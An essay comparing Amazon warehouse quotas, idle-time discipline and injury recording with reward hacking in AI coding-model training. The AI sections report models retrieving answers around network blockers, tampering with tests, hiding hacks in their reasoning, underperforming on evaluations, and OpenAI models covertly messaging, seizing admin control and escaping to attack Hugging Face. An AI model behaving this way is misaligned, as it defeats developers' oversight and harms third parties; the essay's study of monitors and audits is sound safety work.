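Suppose a stower can shelve 300 items an hour and has a target of 250. Each week her employer adds half of any excess to her next target, and it pays nothing for beating the target. At 12 seconds an item, 250 items take her 50 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes an hour to rest or fetch the ladder. If she works at full speed, that margin soon disappears:

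| Week | Target after working at 300 in all earlier weeks | Spare minutes an hour | Ladder trips that fit | Ladder trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 275 | 5 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 287.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 293.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 29.4 |

If she stops at exactly 250, she keeps her ten minutes indefinitely. Her employer sees someone who just meets the target and can't tell whether she could do more.

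Even a fixed target would give her little reason to exceed 250, and the ratchet removes the few reasons she might have, such as pride or wanting a surplus in case her scanner fails later in the week.

The effect is easier to isolate when the employer pays a bonus. In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman published a model of a worker whose target rises with past output. Let b be the bonus for each item above the target, g the share of the excess that the employer adds to the next target, and r the rate at which the worker discounts the future. As long as she stays above the target, the bonus is really worth

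b × r / (r + g)

to her. If b is 10 cents and g is one half, an extra item earns her 10 cents this week. It also raises next week's target by half an item, the following week's by a quarter, and so on, which costs her 5 cents, then 2.5, then 1.25. These losses add up to 10 cents, so her only gain is that she gets the money earlier.

A worker who may soon leave cares less about later targets. Amazon's reported turnover before the pandemic was 150 percent a year, which implies that a worker has roughly a 3 percent chance of leaving in any week. If r is 0.03, the 10-cent bonus is worth about 0.6 cents, so even high turnover leaves most of the ratchet effect in place. In her last week, the bonus is worth the full 10 cents because no later target matters to her.

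This calculation assumes that the target depends on her own output. If it depends on the average of 100 stowers, one stower's extra 50 items an hour raise the average by half an item and the next target by a quarter of an item. She therefore gains almost nothing by holding back, although all 100 would benefit if everyone did. This may be why Roy's coworkers policed one another, since a cut in a job's value presumably affected every man who did that job.

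*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), which uses a real-effort task, notes that anecdotes about workers holding back are plentiful but that the behavior is hard to identify in real workplaces. Company records show what workers produced, not what they could have produced. In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found substantial ratchet effects when neither employers nor workers faced competition, and almost none when either did. A worker with another offer can leave if her employer raises the target, so the employer has to be more careful about raising it.

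Employers can also promise not to raise the target. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) covers union agreements that prohibited employers from cutting piece rates. The promise is more reliable in a contract, because an employer that sees a worker earn 150 points is tempted to break it.

### Fixed targets and rankings

If everyone in a building handles 260 items an hour, a fixed target of 250 puts nobody at risk of a write-up. If the company instead writes up the slowest five percent, it will write up five workers in every hundred, whether the building averages 200 items an hour or 400.

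When workers are ranked against each other, an individual has little reason to fear the ratchet, because her own output barely moves the standard she has to meet. Ranking instead pushes workers to compete. If 100 workers all agree to slow from 300 items an hour to 250, the same five are still at the bottom and everyone gets more rest. But anyone who stays at 300 is safe from discipline, so each worker is tempted to break the agreement.

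Luck can also put most workers in the bottom group at least once a year. If all the workers were equally able and chance decided their order each week, each would have a 92 percent chance of landing in the bottom 5 percent at least once in 50 weeks. With a 3 percent cutoff, the chance would still be 78 percent.

Ranking does have an advantage for workers when a problem slows a whole department. If a conveyor breaks down, everyone's rate falls, which would put them all at risk under a fixed target, but their order need not change. In 2020, Amazon combined the two approaches by writing up the slowest workers only if they were also at half the expected rate or less. Workers could all avoid discipline by staying above that level.

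Amazon's workers also face informal pressure to beat their own records. One told the Senate HELP Committee that when workers reach the expected rate, managers "push you to beat your best number". Some buildings have kiosks where workers can look up their hourly output and, on Thursdays, their ranking against their peers.

### Amazon's changes to its own rules

In August 2020 the Soteria team recommended that Amazon write up the slowest three percent of workers instead of the slowest five percent. The lower cutoff would have reduced the number of workers at risk of a write-up each week by 40 percent. Amazon made the change when it resumed disciplining workers for speed that October, as it told members of Congress the following month. By September 2024 it had gone back to five percent. No public figures isolate the lower cutoff's effect on injuries, and Amazon hasn't said publicly why it reversed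 the change.

While discipline for speed was paused, managers wrote up more workers for behavior, attendance and safety. The Senate HELP Committee took this as a sign of a general focus on discipline. Managers also answer to their superiors for their building's output, so some may have used the remaining kinds of write-up to keep pressure on workers. But the pandemic also brought new rules on distancing and hygiene, which could explain part of the increase.

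Amazon also changed how it counts inactive time, and the new rules may be stricter about short pauses even if they are more lenient in other ways. Under the five-minute allowance of 2020, fifteen pauses of four minutes each would not have counted as inactive time. The later definition of unknown idle time sets no minimum pause length for a worker who is logged on, so if the software applies it literally, the same pauses would count as an hour of idle time.

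Reserving the term "time off task" for totals above an hour also made less difference than it seems, because Amazon disciplines workers for unknown idle time too. The employee who received a written warning in December 2023 had only 48 minutes.

### Closing loopholes in coding environments

Many training tasks for coding models, like the benchmarks that Jain audited, are real bugs with public fixes. To stop its model from copying the fixes, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba removed later changes from each project's history, according to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). This blocked the best-known way to copy a fix, but as training went on, the model began to reconnect projects to GitHub, the website that hosts the originals, or to download fresh copies.

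The team left internet access on because the model also needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it built a blocker that rejected any command containing both a link to a project and a network keyword such as "curl", and told the model why. The team then read through the model's attempts and found that the hacking had effectively stopped.

The report plots scores during training with and without the blocker. Without it, the model learned to retrieve answers through various commands as it became more capable. With it, the average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team saw as a new ability to work on long tasks. Rogero cites these curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. But the curves show only overall scores, so they don't show how many tasks the unblocked model solved without retrieving the answers.

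Other developers have found models reaching the same answers by different routes. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a model searched project histories, downloaded source code directly, obtained it through a package installer, and fetched it with Python's networking tools. A blocker that looks for links to a project could miss the installer, which needs only the package's name. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models also copied the missing code from leftover build files and duplicate folders on the same machine, which no network block would prevent.

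Rogero writes that AI agents often escalate when developers block one method, moving from using leaked answers on the web to working around blocked sites and finally to cyberattacks. Each step did occur, but his examples come from different models at different companies, so they show how far such behavior can go but don't show that a typical model proceeds from one step to the next.

A later Qwen study, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), separates copied solutions from honest ones. Even after the team cleaned up the training tasks, a model retrieved solution files in 4.3 percent of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the testing software passed less often than average, so retrieval tended to earn the reward more often than tampering did.

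The researchers then added a monitor that checked each attempt's commands, network use and file edits against a list of suspicious patterns and penalized matches. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks to add to the list. The results below compare models trained without and with this monitor. "Copied" means a solution passed but triggered the monitor.

| Benchmark | Honest solutions (%) | Copied solutions (%) | All passing solutions (%) |
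|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 40.2 → 60.5 | 28.6 → 0.6 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points while the honest pass rate rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the total would think the monitor had made the model worse. A warehouse manager who stopped virtual picking might likewise see recorded rates fall and conclude that pickers had become slower.

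The same monitor was used both to train the model and to label solutions as honest, so any trick missing from its list would be counted as honest work. The rise in honest solutions may also partly reflect bugs that the first model could have fixed itself but looked up the fixes for instead. Still, honest performance in the unmonitored run dropped sharply late in training, which suggests that the loophole did more than inflate the score.

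Developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, developers used a separate "hack agent" to attack the training environments. It found many loopholes that they had neither seen nor blocked. They fixed these and reran the agent until it could find no more that worked. Training still produced some hacks, though confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts.

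Blocking an exploit early may prevent a model from forming a habit of using it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers blocked the model's attempts to look up fixes in a project's history throughout training. When they later lifted the block, the model's score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use the exploit well, so its attempts to cheat worked less often than ordinary problem-solving.

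### Why a measure can stop working

A proxy can be useful at first and harmful later, even if nobody changes it. Suppose each round of training raises the correctness of a model's code by 4 points. The first round also lowers readability by 1 point, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. If the developer values both equally, the code is 6 points better after three rounds. The fourth round makes no overall difference, and the fifth makes the code worse. After seven rounds the gain is gone, and after ten the code is 15 points worse than at the start, although the correctness score has risen by 4 points every round.

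The developer should therefore stop after the third or fourth round, or start scoring readability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, concerns a fixed proxy that the system keeps optimizing. Updating the proxy helps only if the developer learns in time what has changed, and somebody has to read the code to find that out because the score can't show it.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model becomes more capable. The results for the monitor support regular updates, but they don't prove that every fixed reward will stop working. In *SWE-Master*, a block kept in place throughout training seems to have been enough to stop one narrow exploit. The claim is more plausible for scores that leave out much of what a developer wants, because a more capable model has more ways to exploit the omission.

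### Adding what was left out

*MiMo-V2.6* also shows how developers can revise a score to include a quality it left out. For most coding tasks, an AI grader compares a group of attempts, gives any confirmed hack a score of zero, and ranks the remaining passes by quality. In the earlier median example, the program with stored answers got +0.625, the same as the two honest programs that passed. Resetting the hack's score to zero lowers the group average from 0.375 to 0.25, so the hack gets −0.25 and the two honest programs get +0.75 each.

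Suppose the grader considers one of the honest programs clumsy and gives it half the weight of the other. The software divides their total of 1.5 in that proportion, so the better program gets +1 and the clumsy one gets +0.5. Both still score higher than a program that fails.

In a comparison run without this grading, attempts quickly grew longer and the pass rate became hard to keep raising. The developers found in audits that models trained without it increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass. With the grading, the pass rate kept improving and code changes were smaller and more precise. The omitted quality and the original score seem to have been complements, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of tasks that make each other easier.

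In other cases, adding something the measure had left out reduces the effort given to whatever is still left out. Take the earlier example of an agent with 100 units of effort and a λ of 0.8, and suppose that speed, accuracy and care for the worker's back matter equally. If the score counts only speed, the agent gives 3.7 units to care for the back. Counting accuracy too cuts this to 2.0, although it raises total value from 26.9 to 30.8. Amazon disciplines workers separately for quality errors, which could similarly lead them to take less care of their backs.

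The new measure may also be gamed. An employer could credit the stower with 30 seconds for each ladder trip. If she shelved 240 items in an hour and made 24 trips, the credit would be 12 minutes, and her adjusted rate would be 300 items an hour. But she could log trips she never made. Similarly, the Qwen researchers found that when an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser avoided the problem.

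### Secrecy, randomness and several measures

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers ways to make a measure harder to game, including keeping it secret, randomizing it, using several measures, and choosing the measure after the work is done. It also lists possible drawbacks of these methods, since people need feedback they can understand and resent a system that seems unfair.

If an employer keeps the measure secret, a stower who doesn't know which items count can't favor them, but she also can't tell whether she is in danger of a warning. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee of an "existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is". Quota laws in some states forbid employers to discipline workers for missing an undisclosed quota.

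Keeping the measure secret has fewer drawbacks in AI training, where no such law applies and the model has no wage at risk. Hidden tests stop a model from copying the answers, but training still reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, such as mentions of goblins in OpenAI's case.

Suppose a developer cares about five qualities but can score only one for each group of attempts. If the software picks one at random each time, the average update over many groups is the same as if it had scored all five and averaged them. The signal is noisier, though, so training takes longer.

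An employer could check ladder use on one randomly chosen shift in ten and make the penalty ten times as large, which would keep the average incentive the same as with constant checks. But two stowers who skipped the ladder equally often could receive very different penalties. Most people would find that unfair, and the risk would be especially hard on anyone who depends on the wage. Random checks also don't help with a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

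Using more measures leaves less out, but workers find them harder to follow. How a developer combines them also matters. For some of its tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by two quality scores. A well-written program that fails its tests therefore gets nothing, but it could still earn points if the scores were added.

A developer can store a model's attempts and rescore them after finding a flaw in the grader. An employer could also apply a new standard to its workers' scans from last month, but the workers would reasonably object that they had never had a chance to meet it.

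Manheim also suggests imagining how people might game a measure before adopting it. Xiaomi's hack agent automates this exercise. An employer could ask experienced workers to do the same, but they would give away tricks they may need later. The agent has no similar reason to withhold an exploit.

### Starting again from an earlier copy

During training, developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints. If a new measure turns out badly, they can return to the checkpoint from before the change, which contains nothing the model learned afterward. They can also train several copies on different measures and keep the best one, as Xiaomi did on a small scale when it compared runs with and without its grader.

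An employer can try a new target in one building first, but it can't make the workers there forget the trial. In a 1963 book on two British factories, Tom Lupton described how groups of workers learned by trial and error which responses to a pay scheme brought disadvantages, and passed this on to newcomers. Workers who have seen one rate cut have reason to expect another, even if the manager who made it has left. Amazon's high turnover probably weakens this memory, though online communities like those Cheon and Erickson studied can preserve some of it.

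Developers don't always roll back training after they find an exploit. Rogero recounts that for more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access and patched the flaws, but continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterward they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

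Patching the system closed specific loopholes but left the habits that training had already reinforced. An earlier checkpoint would not have had them, although further training on the same tasks might have produced them again. Returning to that checkpoint would also have meant discarding weeks of expensive computation, which gives a developer a reason to patch and continue.

Even after training restarts, a new model could begin with some knowledge of tricks that its predecessors had to discover. Developers publish accounts of the exploits they find, and those accounts can end up in the text they train later models on.

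### Whether models have a reason to hold back

The standard also rises in AI training. Because the software compares each attempt with its group's average, a passing program gets +0.625 when three of eight pass, +0.125 when seven do, and nothing when all eight do. Developers therefore move on to harder tasks, and before training began, the Qwen team filtered out tasks that were too easy.

This resembles the stower's rising target, but ordinary training has no way to reinforce holding back. If seven programs pass and the model deliberately fails with the eighth, that attempt gets −0.875. Failing might lead the developer to keep the tasks easy next month, but next month's scores don't count toward this month's update. The update therefore makes deliberate failure less likely, whereas the stower loses nothing by stopping at 250 and keeps her ten minutes.

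A ratchet effect in AI would require a model that predicts its results will influence later tasks or training and acts on that prediction. Models can sometimes recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it when they predict that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. Roy's machinists limited their output to protect their future pay. Training gives a model nothing comparable to protect unless it has somehow acquired goals that extend beyond the current task, so Roy's study can't be used to estimate how common such models are.

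## Checking the work instead of the score

An employer or developer who revises a measure still judges the work by a number. The alternative is oversight, meaning any check that does not rely on the rewarded measure. If the stower's employer begins to count misplaced items as well as scans, that adds another measurement, which becomes part of the score as soon as a high count brings discipline. An experienced colleague could instead watch her for half an hour and judge independently whether a careful person could meet the target. That colleague may notice that she never fetches the ladder, even though nobody thought to count ladder trips.

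Judgment is independent only if the checker looks at evidence other than the score and has nothing to gain from a high score. A human check can fail both conditions. Amazon's low-level managers talk to their slowest workers in person during audits, but the conversation is about the workers' rate. One audit form obtained by the Senate HELP Committee includes a question about whether the worker takes less than one second to read the screen and identify the number of items. Software can meet both conditions, as hidden tests do if nobody uses the results to reward the model.

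### How managers interpret idle time

Amazon's tracking software records a gap between scans but not the reason. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that it automatically tracks only "direct" work, such as stowing and packing. Somebody has to enter other work, such as restocking stations and training new staff, by hand. One worker who teaches others enters a code for it, because otherwise the system shows no activity. Scanners also log people out without warning, and a broken conveyor can lower a worker's numbers.

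When there is a gap, the worker explains what happened (one interviewee called this "bridging" dead time), and the manager decides whether to clear the gap or treat it as the worker's fault. Another interviewee said managers sometimes believed him and sometimes gave him a verbal warning for something he couldn't help. The system showed a third on an hour-long break while she was working. She thought that getting on well with her managers had kept her out of trouble, and that others might not be so lucky.

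Without this discretion, a faulty scanner could get someone fired. But the outcome depends heavily on the manager. The manager who excused 14 of 48 idle minutes for restroom trips in December 2023 had to decide how long such trips should take, and another might have excused all 48. The same disciplinary records include two cases in which a manager took more than ten days to tell the worker about the consequences. Few people can account for a particular ten minutes that much later. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee about timing everything on a watch, and another about carrying a notebook. Workers would be better protected if they could promptly take a disputed gap to someone outside their manager's department.

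### Managers with targets of their own

Amazon's managers have targets to meet too. One told the committee that her superiors cared about results and that, if hers were poor, they would say she should have done her audits. When a warehouse misses its daily goals, its managers must explain the failure to site and regional leaders.

One of the figures is throughput per hour, the number of items handled divided by the hours worked. A worker told Cheon and Erickson that managers often "hide hours in the system" to protect it. Suppose a department handles 40,000 items in 200 hours, or 200 an hour. If its manager hides 10 of those hours, the figure rises to about 211, and the department looks 5 percent more productive without handling anything extra. This might spare a slow worker from being questioned, but anyone who later uses the record to set a target will think the work takes less time than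 it does.

Only one interviewee described this practice, so it may be rare. Still, the managers who can correct the tracking system's mistakes also have a reason to introduce new ones.

A manager's attention can narrow without any dishonesty. A worker who helped run a picking department said "you have to stop trying to think of everyone as a person" because there are so many rates to calculate. On busy days she sometimes sent someone to pick for ten hours and forgot to say hello. She was well placed to notice when a picker was in pain, but her attention was on calculating rates.

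### First aid and the injury count

Employers keep their own injury records, which limits the records' value as a check on speed, even though picking faster does not hide an injury. Federal rules require employers to record an injury that leads to death, time off, restricted work, a transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The rules define first aid as a list of 14 simple measures, including ice and over-the-counter painkillers. Whether a strained shoulder is recorded can therefore depend on whether it gets only ice or a doctor prescribes stronger treatment.

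Amazon warehouses have first-aid centers, which were formerly called AMCARE. The Senate HELP Committee alleges that the centers' staff delayed sending injured workers to doctors, and that this may have lowered the number of recorded injuries. It cites a 2022 Amazon presentation on how to prevent "Day 1 Send Outs", which are referrals to a doctor on the day a worker reports an injury. Some workers also described a rule that they had to wait 21 days. One man in Missouri who had twisted his leg said he went for ice every 90 minutes for two weeks. When he saw a doctor, a scan showed a torn meniscus. A safety specialist said staff were supposed to do everything in their power to keep injuries from becoming recordable.

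OSHA inspectors raised similar concerns. At a Texas warehouse, they found that Amazon had listed only 7 percent of 476 injuries as recordable. At a New York warehouse, they found 11 injuries over a month and a half that Amazon should have recorded but hadn't. Near St. Louis, some workers had returned to the first-aid center at least 20 times for the same injury, which OSHA said could no longer be considered first aid.

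Amazon denies using the centers to delay treatment or hide injuries. It says employees can seek outside care whenever they wish, and that the allegations are based on anonymous anecdotes and a citation at one warehouse, where staff had allegedly not followed company procedure. It also says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal hardly applies to Amazon's own presentation or to OSHA's letters about warehouses in New Jersey, Florida, Texas and Missouri. But the presentation describes early treatment as a way to reduce the need for doctors, which would help workers if it succeeded. A low share of recordable injuries is also weak evidence by itself, because the injury total includes small cuts.

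OSHA later withdrew a citation over outside medical care at a New York sorting center. Amazon said the citation lacked merit, while OSHA told Retail Dive it was deferring to federal prosecutors. The federal Department of Labor said its December 2024 settlement with Amazon did not affect the prosecutors' investigation into whether the company fraudulently hid its true injury rates. There is good evidence that some warehouses failed to record injuries, but it does not prove that Amazon set out to hide them.

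Poor recording is also common elsewhere. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* cites research in Washington State in which 90 percent of employers failed to record injuries correctly for a national survey.

A check becomes another proxy when it is subject to the same incentives as the work it checks, even if nobody plans to deceive anyone. A former regional safety employee told the committee that safety leaders pressed first-aid teams to keep numbers down. Staff under that pressure can lower the injury rate by preventing injuries or by keeping injured workers away from doctors, and the rate doesn't show which they did.

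### Tests, model graders and human reviewers

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* evaluates AI developers' checks on three qualities. A check is scalable if it is practical to run on every attempt in training, faithful if it reflects what the user wants, and robust if it stays accurate when a model trains against it. The team argues that each common check lacks one of these. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and more faithful, but a capable model can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow to score millions of attempts.

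A second, stricter set of tests can reveal gaming if the developer keeps it out of the reward. When Hu and colleagues trained their four small models on weak tests, they used the stricter tests only to audit the results. In one version of the experiment, the share of programs that passed the weak tests rose for all four models, while the share that passed the stricter tests stayed near zero. Anyone who saw only the weak-test results would have thought the models were learning to program.

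Although the strict check was independent of the reward, it used the same inputs as the weak tests, so a program that stored the expected answers could pass both. In another version of the experiment, most of the programs that the two Qwen models got past the strict check were of this kind.

AI judges can look for problems that no test covers. To find flawed training tasks, the Qwen team built a judge that explores a task's files and decides whether its instructions are clear and whether its tests match them. The team compared the judge's verdicts with human ones using an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. The best versions scored about 95 on clarity but only 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. Matching matters more for reward hacking, because a mismatched test can reward a program that doesn't do what the instructions ask.

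The team also used AI judges to score web pages on 671 tasks. The judges' average scores ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.81 for one judge and 0.91 for the other. But on pairs of pages, the judges agreed with people in only 34 to 41 percent of cases, and the judge with the better ranking agreed less often. Ties may explain part of the low agreement. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, as they would over many training updates, but a judge's consistent preference for something irrelevant, like the one for goblins in OpenAI's reward model, would not.

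People don't always check work well either. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites surveys in which 84 percent of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half didn't trust the output. Less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing the results. A reviewer who can't follow a program may only check that the tests passed, which catches nothing the tests missed. Suppose tests miss 10 of every 100 faulty programs. A reviewer who independently catches 80 percent of faulty programs would miss only 2 of those 10, but one who relies on the test results would miss all 10.

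Human review is more practical as an audit than as a reward. If 5 percent of a model's passing programs are hacks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A skilled reviewer can read 60 programs in a few days, though nobody could read every program in a training run. Hong and colleagues similarly used secret inspections in their factory experiment and found defects that did not affect the bonus.

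### Coding agents that outgrow their checks

Programmers have usually assumed that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents are reversing this. The agents can now write large programs quickly, but users often can't say exactly what they wanted until they see a program that gets it wrong. Training makes the problem worse, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

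The team describes a cycle in which a new check at first guides the model toward better work, but eventually the model either learns to fool it or passes so often that the score no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. The developer then has to build a better check, and the cycle starts again. The team's own monitor for copied solutions, with its growing list of tricks, followed this pattern.

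As further support, the team cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behavior. But a developer needs to check only the programs that a model actually writes, and can require the model to supply evidence that they work. In *Vero* (2026), for example, AI agents build software and write mathematical proofs that it meets a specification, and a proof checker verifies every step. The benchmark counts a task as solved only if the agent proves the whole specification, because agents could inflate a partial score by proving the easy parts.

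A proof of this kind is very hard to fake. But it shows only that a program meets its written specification, which may leave out something the user cares about. Checking a program has therefore become harder than writing one mainly where nobody has stated precisely what the program should do, as is the case for much ordinary software.

For long, open-ended tasks, the Qwen team uses an AI evaluator that inspects the finished program over several rounds. They found that training on examples it chose worked better than training on random ones. This is encouraging, but choosing better than chance is much easier than reliably recognizing a bad program.

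They also use users' reactions to check the work, since users know best what they wanted. An AI judge read records of conversations with a coding assistant and labeled how users reacted to each piece of work. About 77 percent of reactions were neutral, 20 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Most satisfied users seem to move on to their next request without comment, but a user who hasn't yet noticed a bug might do the same. The judge also had to note when a complaint was unfair, such as when the assistant had done exactly what the user asked.

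Adding any of these checks to the reward creates another risk. Studies cited by Hu and colleagues suggest that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misconduct. Developers who use a monitor in training therefore need at least one other check that never influences training.

### What each side can inspect

Developers can examine a model's behavior in ways that an employer cannot examine a worker's.

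| | Warehouse worker | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same situation with one change | Only roughly, because the worker remembers and gets tired | Yes, from a saved starting point |
| Inspect each step | Scans and camera footage, but not pain or effort | Commands and file changes, but not always the reasons for them |
| Compare copies that differ in one respect | No, only similar workers | Yes |
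| Ask for an explanation | Yes, and other people can often confirm it | Yes, but training may have shaped the answer |
| Appeal or testify | Yes, sometimes at a risk to the job | No |

Coding work is especially easy to inspect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a coding agent can work in an isolated environment, version control shows every change to the files, and developers can often undo a failed change. It adds that checks are incomplete even for coding. An agent that negotiates with customers or orders supplies would be harder to check, because nobody can undo actions such as phone calls.

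Replaying a model's work also helps developers decide which steps to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) sampled alternative actions at each step of a coding agent's work and replayed them to see what followed. Its preliminary study of the model MiniMax-M2.7 checked only the steps at which the agent was about to finish, which were 4 percent of the total. The agent solved 76.6 percent of its tasks at 1.29 times the usual cost. Checks at regular intervals helped less. Amazon's software follows a worker's scans all day, but a manager who wants to know whether the job is safe might learn more from watching the last hour of a shift, when people are tired.

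Rerunning a model can also separate explanations that fit the same behavior. When researchers told DeepSeek v4 Pro that a test was back on, its cheating stopped, which showed that the model was responding to the test. No employer could run the same comparison on the stower who skips the ladder. If a manager lowered her target and asked her to repeat the afternoon, she would be more tired and would know that someone was watching. A model may also suspect a test, but a developer can vary the signs of testing across many copies and see whether the model's behavior changes.

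### Asking a worker and asking a model

Employers and regulators have an advantage over developers because workers can tell them what the records leave out. In *SDNY Amazon Warehouse Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York asks warehouse workers, supervisors and first-aid staff for information on injuries, the pace of work and injury reporting. OSHA's settlement gives inspectors access to witnesses as well as documents at the sites where OSHA had cited hazards. Amazon says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of safety feedback from its employees in 2023.

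Outsiders can often test what a worker says, although workers can be mistaken or have a grievance, and Amazon reasonably objects that it can't investigate an anonymous story. The man in Missouri said his leg was badly hurt, and the scan confirmed it. His pain was evidence from outside Amazon's scoring system. Workers also sometimes stay silent. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* notes that injury statistics ultimately depend on what workers report, and that many have difficulty reporting injuries to their supervisors.

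A model's account of its own work has no comparable outside source. Hu and colleagues examined the reasoning that models they had trained wrote alongside hacked programs. In two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the hack or presented it as legitimate about 30 percent of the time. In Llama and Gemma models, it did so nearly every time, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment. One small model correctly identified the tricks as reward hacks when the researchers asked about them, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

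Reading the reasoning would have exposed most of the hacks in the Qwen models but almost none in the other two. An admission of hacking is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one does little to show that a model didn't hack. The Senate committee could learn a great deal from interviewing 135 workers, whereas 135 copies of one model might all repeat the same mistake.

### The cost of constant monitoring

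Monitoring is unpleasant for workers and can harm their health. Several workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they were afraid to use the restroom because it would add to their idle time. One was embarrassed to have to explain a medical condition to superiors. Project Soteria's team had also linked discipline to stress and fear of dismissal. A worker told Cheon and Erickson that the constantly changing rate on her screen put too much pressure on her and wasn't even accurate.

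Discipline probably causes much of this harm, and the evidence doesn't show how harmful the monitoring would be without it. But workers' dignity matters even when monitoring leads to no penalty. Amazon surveys its workers on whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person", so the company evidently knows about the complaint.

No comparable evidence shows that recording an AI model's commands harms the model. The clearer drawbacks are the computation and reviewers' time required, and the loss of privacy for the people who use the model. The Qwen team analyzed conversations from more than 125,000 sessions with senior engineers at its own company. Closely monitoring an AI assistant at work can therefore also involve close monitoring of the employees who use it.

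A developer can reasonably record every step a coding model takes in a sealed test environment. An employer who recorded workers the same way would add to the harm the recording was meant to detect. In a warehouse, it makes more sense to look more closely at the performance target, the managers who enforce it and the people who record injuries.

### Who checks the developer

The lesson about managers applies almost directly to AI companies, because people run them. An employee who audits a model may know that a bad result will delay its release and disappoint colleagues. That gives the auditor a reason to choose an easy test or to explain away a suspicious program, much as a warehouse manager has a reason to hide hours.

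An honest audit can also lose its value if a company uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, all of which hack in 5 percent of their passing programs, and an auditor reads 60 of those programs from each. There is about a 38 percent chance that at least one version will show no hacks. If the developer releases that version and advertises its clean record, customers will get a model that hacks as often as the others. A new sample would probably reveal this, but only if someone takes it after the developer has chosen.

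Outside examiners reduce the conflict of interest, but they need information and legal power. According to the Senate HELP Committee, since 2017 OSHA has been able to cite record-keeping violations only from the previous six months, which makes a long pattern hard to establish. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that the agency is missing injury data from employers and may not have been allowed to carry out nearly 500 of its inspections. An outside examiner of an AI developer would have similar trouble if the company decided which logs to hand over. Access to the model would help more, because the examiner could run new tests instead of relying on the developer's records.
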